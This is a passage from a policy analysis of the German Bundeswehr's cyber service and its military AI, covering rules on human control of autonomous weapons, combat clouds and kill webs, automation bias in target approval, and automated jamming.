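The ministry indicates that a city may require more interaction than the sea, but not that a person must approve every strike there. The words "whenever possible" also create a problem if the enemy jams the radio link after launch, because interaction is then impossible. Section 3.3.5 does not determine whether the munition would then break off the attack or continue alone. A simple rule would close much of this gap: over a city, a munition that loses its link must abort unless a person has already marked its target.

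### SWP's demand and the case for national rules

Seven years before the AI concept, a paper from the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute that advises the government and the Bundestag, suggested that the Defence Ministry set out what Germany meant by "human control" in a strategy document. *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (Dahlmann and Dickow 2019) argued that Germany should first define the term if it wanted to live up to its call for an international "Ächtung" of LAWS. The aim was to make international regulation of both their development and use possible.

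In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (2021), the SWP researchers Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs shared Rosert's objection to regulating LAWS as a category of weapon. They added that engineers can spread autonomous functions across a network, and that a definition based on technology would soon be outdated. They therefore saw the Red Cross's definition as a possible solution. They thought states broadly agreed on the concept of human control but not on how to put it into practice. The researchers warned that the lack of agreed rules affected the FCAS combat aircraft, EU defence funding and cooperation in NATO.

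Sauer wanted Germany to set its own national rules first. He thought waiting for the UN had become pointless, because consensus in Geneva had been out of reach even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. With national rules, Germany could argue more credibly for an international agreement. The Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and France had adopted a military ethics committee's report as its guideline, but Germany had nothing comparable. Sauer proposed that the Bundeswehr require effective human control over all its weapons. He also wanted it to forgo weapons for which such control cannot be guaranteed, and weapons that target only people, using profiles such as faces, body heat or gait.

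The AI concept meets part of these demands. It is a Defence Ministry document, as SWP had suggested, and its nine conditions are much more specific than the promises in the coalition agreements. A commander can apply the requirement to limit targets, time and area. But in section 3.3.5 the ministry does not renounce weapons that use human target profiles, and in footnote 11 it still defines LAWS by features such as lethality and learning. Sauer had dismissed that kind of definition years earlier as useless in regulatory practice.

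Dahlmann, who later moved from SWP to the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, told the Bundestag that the task was to determine which decisions people must make in which situations, and where machine support makes sense. The ministry's concept does this only in outline. The ministry assigns most of its conditions to "people" without separating the duties of developers, commanders and operators, and it compares sea and city without setting a rule for either. Sauer expected the details to appear in the tactics and procedures of each type of unit, from frigate to infantry platoon. Armies rarely publish those, so the Bundeswehr may have better rules than outsiders can see.

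SWP's point about networks is harder to address in a manual. The nine conditions apply to "weapon systems with autonomous AI functions", but a drone could photograph a street, a model on a server could find a vehicle in the image, and an artillery battery could fire at it. None of the three would have to be an autonomous weapon by itself. The ministry hopes to combine AI and weapon systems ad hoc to overwhelm enemy commanders, an approach known as "mosaic warfare". The conditions require the weapon to be predictable, but testers cannot try every combination beforehand. CIR could supply the infrastructure for such a combination without owning any of the weapons in it.

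### The argument from speed

The military objection to more human involvement is that people are slow. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a report by the Bundestag's technology assessment office (TAB), explains that an autonomous weapon loses no time sending data to an operator or waiting for a decision. The Defence Ministry warns in its concept that opponents may increasingly leave attack decisions to fully autonomous systems, which would make the battlefield more lethal for German soldiers. The ministry considers more AI support indispensable to keep pace.

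The AfD members asked whether the Bundeswehr could still defend itself effectively against large drone swarms if human control became impossible. The government answered that there was no such danger and that the Bundeswehr always complied with the law when using AI, but it explained little. A better answer would use the ministry's distinction between control and interaction, under which soldiers could set the limits of the defence in advance and leave individual shots to the machine.

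Sauer argues that regulation would not put the Bundeswehr at a disadvantage. In his view, it would not use autonomous weapons against people anyway, and it could still use other systems against military targets as long as people kept effective control. He also doubts that soldiers would want to leave everything to software that an enemy can easily deceive. His examples, such as image recognition that mistook turtles for rifles, date from 2022. AI has improved a great deal since, but opponents still have good reason to look for new ways to deceive it. Sauer also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than anyone can stop them, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes on financial markets.

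His claim that rules bring no military disadvantage is probably too strong. If an operator has to choose every target in a town, some targets will escape, and an enemy without such rules may strike first. The speed argument is convincing for defence against missiles and drones, where the defender is shooting at machines and a few seconds can decide whether a crew survives. It is much less convincing for a planned attack with a munition that can circle for over an hour, because the operator will often have time to look at the target.

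## AI as data processing and decision support: how CIR's leaders describe it

Speed is also the main theme when CIR's leaders talk about AI. They say AI can process more data than soldiers can, so commanders know more and can decide sooner.

### From a pilot project to the "kill web"

CIR took up AI early. Klaus-Hardy Mühleck, then head of the Defence Ministry's cyber and IT department, wrote in the foreign-policy journal IP in summer 2018 that the Bundeswehr was using or testing AI in a few places. KdoCIR's joint situation centre was one of the pilot projects. Ludwig Leinhos, the first Inspector, took stock of the service's early years in *3 Jahre Organisationsbereich CIR* (2020), a special issue of the defence-technology magazine wehrtechnik. His successor, Thomas Daum, made the more detailed statements on AI. In Defence IQ's *Building the Digital Backbone of Modern Warfare*, a pre-conference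 interview, Daum discussed the war in Ukraine and the growing role of AI in defence intelligence.

In early 2026, Daum said in *Neue Dimensionen* (2026), an issue of the Bundeswehr's magazine Y, that drones or artillery in Ukraine attack a system almost as soon as reconnaissance has found it. He said armed forces therefore have to collect all their data, evaluate them with AI and make them available to the commander. He added that the "kill chain", which he defined as the process from detecting an enemy target to engaging it, was getting ever shorter.

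Daum also described a case in which AI does more than inform the commander. When drones and missiles approach, the defence has to assess the threat, decide which to shoot down first and assign a weapon to each. He said only automation will ensure survival in that situation, because people will no longer be able to do these tasks. He added that this was already happening.

In March 2026 Armin Fleischmann, then head of planning at KdoCIR and now Daum's deputy, discussed the "combat cloud" on SpaceWatch.Global's *Space Café Radio*. According to the podcast's summary, CIR wants to connect all available sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and use AI to process the data and speed up decisions. In Table.Media's *Space* (2026), published the same month, Fleischmann said that allies must be able to join such systems quickly.

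In April Daum ruled out the American data-analysis company Palantir for the planned military cloud and AI project. He called it "unthinkable" at present to give a company's staff access to national German data, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026). His objection concerned who sees the data, not how much the software should influence the choice of targets.

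On 3 September 2026 Daum spoke about the combat cloud and the "kill web" (Stache 2026, *Cyber-Inspekteur zu Combat Cloud, Kill Web und Bundeswehr-Satelliten*). A kill chain links a particular sensor to a particular weapon. In a kill web, any sensor can activate any weapon in near-real time, according to *The BattleWeb*, a British text on the idea. This description leaves open whether a person intervenes between sensor and weapon. In October Daum told journalists that AI-driven hacking troubled him even in his sleep. He was worried about attackers exploiting software flaws ever faster (Schurter 2026, *Bundeswehr-Inspekteur zu KI-Hacks*).

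No known statement by Leinhos, Daum or Fleischmann addresses LAWS. Daum's remark about missile defence comes closest. It is consistent with the ministry's policy, which allows human control without human interaction in such cases, but not with the description of AI as only supporting a human decision-maker.

KdoCIR's AI officer, a lieutenant colonel who appears in the Bundeswehr magazine under the pseudonym Maximilian Heimer, rejected the idea that AI is uncontrollable in principle. He argued that the tests the Bundeswehr already requires when it buys equipment can make a system's workings transparent, though never with complete certainty, and added that a car can break down too. He also said that people are slower than machines, get tired and let emotions influence them, while AI is considerably more reliable under conditions for which it has had enough training.

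That last condition is hard to meet in war, because the enemy partly controls the circumstances. Frank Sauer pointed out in the same article that hardly anyone has thousands of pictures of a Russian T-72 tank in different landscapes, and that laying tyres on a vehicle could be enough to fool the software. Heimer's comparison is also an argument for letting machines make some decisions, which goes beyond decision support.

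### What CIR does with AI

Much of CIR's AI work starts with sensors. The service is responsible for the Bundeswehr's reconnaissance and communications satellites, and Daum wants to add many small satellites to the few large ones. Since the start of 2026 the Bundeswehr has also used SPOCK, a network of radar satellites from the Finnish company Iceye and Germany's Rheinmetall. Euronews (2026) reported that these satellites can record movements on the ground at night and through cloud. As the number of satellites grows, they produce more images than analysts can study, so software has to help sort them.

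The same applies to radio and radar signals. Three new reconnaissance ships, due from 2029, will use machine learning to evaluate large amounts of data almost in real time. The PEGASUS reconnaissance aircraft will capture and classify more signals automatically than its predecessor. CIR's digitalisation centre is helping to develop iRec, a program that continuously searches the internet for the source of suspected disinformation and evaluates text, video and sound for the military situation report.

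The AI laboratory in Nienburg works closer to the troops. The Bundeswehr reported in October 2026 that the laboratory's small team does its research on a military training area, with Electronic Warfare Battalion 912 as the test group. The team's task is to develop new electronic warfare technology suited to defending Germany and its allies.

To locate a transmitter, soldiers take a bearing on its signal, move and take another. The two lines cross roughly where the transmitter stands, and a third bearing narrows the area. AI could help beforehand by picking out the few signals worth locating. A located transmitter may well become a target. The Bundeswehr notes in its magazine that troops can intercept radio traffic from enemy command posts and then attack the posts directly.

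Some of the work concerns weapons more directly. Daum said that CIR's digitalisation centre and the procurement office were running projects ranging from AI in drones to the Bundeswehr's own combat cloud. The centre has also drawn up principles for software-defined defence, and in May 2025 it gained a unit to put them into practice. During a drone trial at the army's combat training centre in late 2025, operators asked for new functions, developers programmed them overnight and the soldiers had them the next day. That pace is impressive in a trial, but in a war it would leave only one night for any new validation that the ministry's rules require.

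### The argument for treating CIR's AI separately

The Bundeswehr (2026) said in August that people should continue to make the important decisions, with support from AI systems. The underlying argument is that CIR's AI processes data and a person decides whether to use force, so a dispute about weapons without human control does not concern CIR.

The Defence Ministry's complaint that the public confuses military AI with LAWS supports this view and is partly justified. The Bundeswehr's AI database has more than 400 entries, including programs that predict when a frigate needs repairs or search the Eurofighter's technical documents. Critics of military AI also recognise this range. In a 2021 article, FIfF, an association of German computer scientists, listed uses from warehouse logistics and medical care to target recognition and autonomous weapons. It placed combat clouds between these extremes,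 under tactical decision support. The argument for separating CIR's AI from the LAWS debate has to hold for combat clouds as well as for repair schedules.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose an enemy air-defence launcher is hidden in a wood across the Lithuanian border. A radar satellite images the area at night. CIR's troops in Lithuania, who have monitored the electromagnetic spectrum there since January 2025 to support the German brigade, pick up a short radar signal.

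Software first *filters* the new images by comparing them with older ones and passing on those in which something has changed. This is ordinary data processing, but it already influences the outcome, because no analyst will look at an image that the software has discarded. If it discards the wrong one, the launcher survives and may shoot down an aircraft.

Next, a model *classifies* the object as a launcher and gives a probability. The cover of the Bundeswehr's magazine has a stylised illustration of this step, showing a forest from above in which AI has marked tanks, drones and infantry under the heading "Feindliche Kräfte" (enemy forces). The heading combines two judgements. A model can recognise a tank by its shape, but someone has to know whose tank it is to call it an enemy's.

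CIR's Joint Intelligence Center then combines all the information into one picture for the Bundeswehr and its allies. At this stage, software can link the radar signal to the object in the wood. A correct link turns two weak clues into strong evidence, but if the signal came from somewhere else, a timber lorry appears to the commander as a well-confirmed launcher.

After that, software can *rank* the launcher above other targets and *recommend* a weapon. The army has tested something similar, called Recce Strike, which links reconnaissance and attack very closely. Helsing's program Altra evaluates data from several sensors, a soldier directs the process, and a loitering munition such as the HX-2 receives the data it needs to find the target. In November 2026 Helsing presented Clarity, an AI platform built from software agents that recognises and assigns targets, according to hartpunkt's *Helsing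 stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026). Clarity is a company product with no known link to CIR.

Finally, an officer approves the strike, choosing from a list that software has filtered, labelled, linked and put in order. Nothing in the example is a LAWS, and a person has made the decision. Sauer divides an attack into six steps, and here the software has done much of the finding, fixing and tracking, and part of the selecting. The claim that AI "only" processes data is fair for the first sorting of images but misleading for a ranked list of targets with a weapon proposed for each.

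### Does the person still decide?

People tend to defer to machines that are usually right. The best-known military example is Lavender, an Israeli program that marked suspected militants in Gaza, which *The BattleWeb* cites as a reference point. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military answered that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently. That answer is close to the German argument for decision support. German rules and wars are different, but the example suggests that formal approval is weak evidence of a good decision.

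Time pressure makes this worse. If software proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each, including the time to read the proposal. Daum's account of a shrinking kill chain suggests this kind of pressure. Once machines do the search in moments, the person is the slowest part of the chain, and anyone who wants to shorten it further will look to cut the time that person takes.

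The third objection concerns the network as a whole. Bhila (2025), in *Investigating the kill cloud*, argues that a "kill cloud" has rapidly replaced the kill chain in which people analysed data, understood them and decided. He believes this encourages domination and violence against distant populations. This goes too far as a description of the Bundeswehr, since the soldier in Recce Strike still directs the process. But the Bundeswehr is open about the purpose of such networks. Uranos KI, a surveillance system for the brigade in Lithuania that the Bundestag approved in December 2025, is supposed to improve and speed up the chain between sensors, headquarters and weapons. The first two battalions should have it by mid-2027. A network with that purpose is hard to describe as separate from the use of force.

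Critics inside and outside the military say the debate misses much of this. In *Automatisierter Krieg* (Blätter, 2026), Leon Oelschläger complains that armed forces are letting technology select targets while hardly anyone discusses the ethical and legal questions. Matthias Klaus, in *Wars without LAWS* (2022), a paper for the Bundeswehr think tank GIDS, asked which potentially larger benefits and risks of other military AI the focus on LAWS conceals, and warned that Western states could fall behind in developing or regulating such AI. Like Klaus, the ministry thinks LAWS get too much attention, but it uses this to defend its other AI, whereas Klaus sees it as a reason to examine that AI more closely.

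### Training, checks and the cost of delay

Supporters of decision support can answer that soldiers learn to question the machine. AI has long been part of the curriculum at the Bundeswehr's staff college in Hamburg, according to a Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung article on the college. That helps future senior officers, but a lieutenant may be the one who approves a drone strike. The training also has to be thorough. In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found in 2024 that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those with the least experience were slightly too sceptical, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not soldiers at war, but the result suggests that a short course could leave soldiers too trusting of AI.

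Officers can also check whether a proposal is plausible. In the example, an analyst could look at the original radar image and check whether the signal came from that wood. The Bundeswehr's planned search engine for its intranet will name its sources so that users can verify the answers, and a targeting program could do the same with images and intercepts. In chaotic situations, according to Sauer, the person must also understand why the AI has chosen a target, which takes more than 36 seconds.

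Practising without AI is another safeguard. Daum, speaking about disrupted GPS signals, recommended backup systems and, if necessary, "the good old analogue map", and said that soldiers should never trust technology blindly. The advice also applies to AI, although staff who have always received a finished situation picture will need regular exercises to build one by hand, and will be much slower than with AI.

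The strongest argument against giving officers more time to check AI results is that the Bundeswehr already decides too slowly. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* blames slow decision cycles and the lack of combat clouds for the delays. As in the dispute over autonomous weapons, the fear is that a faster enemy will strike first. However, most of the time that AI saves is in the search for targets. If it cuts the search for a launcher from two hours to two minutes, the Bundeswehr can give the officer a few more minutes to look at the result. Only targets that are about to move or fire leave no time for this.

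### Jamming and cyber attacks

CIR also fights with its own equipment. The Bundeswehr's magazine describes mobile sensors and "effectors" (transmitters that disrupt, alter or suppress signals) as the service's "Waffensysteme" (weapon systems).

An AI-controlled jammer could carry out a whole attack alone, detecting a radio signal, classifying it as an enemy drone's, choosing a frequency, jamming it and checking whether the drone has stopped responding, all before an operator could react. It would still not be a LAWS, because it does not use lethal force against people. Even the Red Cross's broader definition requires the use of "force", and it is doubtful whether radio waves count.

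The harm can still be serious. Daum said that GPS interference near NATO's eastern border, very probably from Russia, had disrupted civilian flights and forced some to divert when pilots had to rely on their instruments in bad weather. Cyber attacks can spread further from their target. In a fictional scenario in the magazine, an attack through an energy company's IT supplier leaves about 100,000 people in Berlin without electricity, and two hospitals must move patients because their emergency power is running out. A German operation against a military network could spread similarly if civilians depended on the same supplier, and software that found and exploited flaws on its own would leave less time to notice the spread.

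There are good reasons to keep jammers out of a ban on LAWS. Jamming usually ends when the transmitter is switched off, and it is often the least violent way to stop a drone. But automatic jamming should still have rules. Humanitarian law protects civilians here too, and if CIR's effectors are weapon systems, as the Bundeswehr calls them, the ministry's conditions for human control should apply to those with autonomous AI functions. It would also make sense to limit the time and area of jamming and to list frequencies that the software may never block, such as those of air traffic control and the emergency services.

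Electronic warfare also affects how autonomous other weapons become. A drone that loses its radio link has to abort or continue without an operator, unless it can be controlled by cable. In Ukraine, both sides have therefore used drones on thin fibre-optic cables, and some drones steer themselves over the last stretch. *Bundeswehr bei elektronischer Kampfführung unterlegen* (2026) reports that Daum said in October 2026 that the Bundeswehr was inferior to Russia in electronic warfare. The weaker German radio links are, the stronger the case for drones that can attack without them. CIR could keep more weapons under an operator's direct control by protecting those links, but its own jamming gives opponents a reason to use more autonomous weapons.
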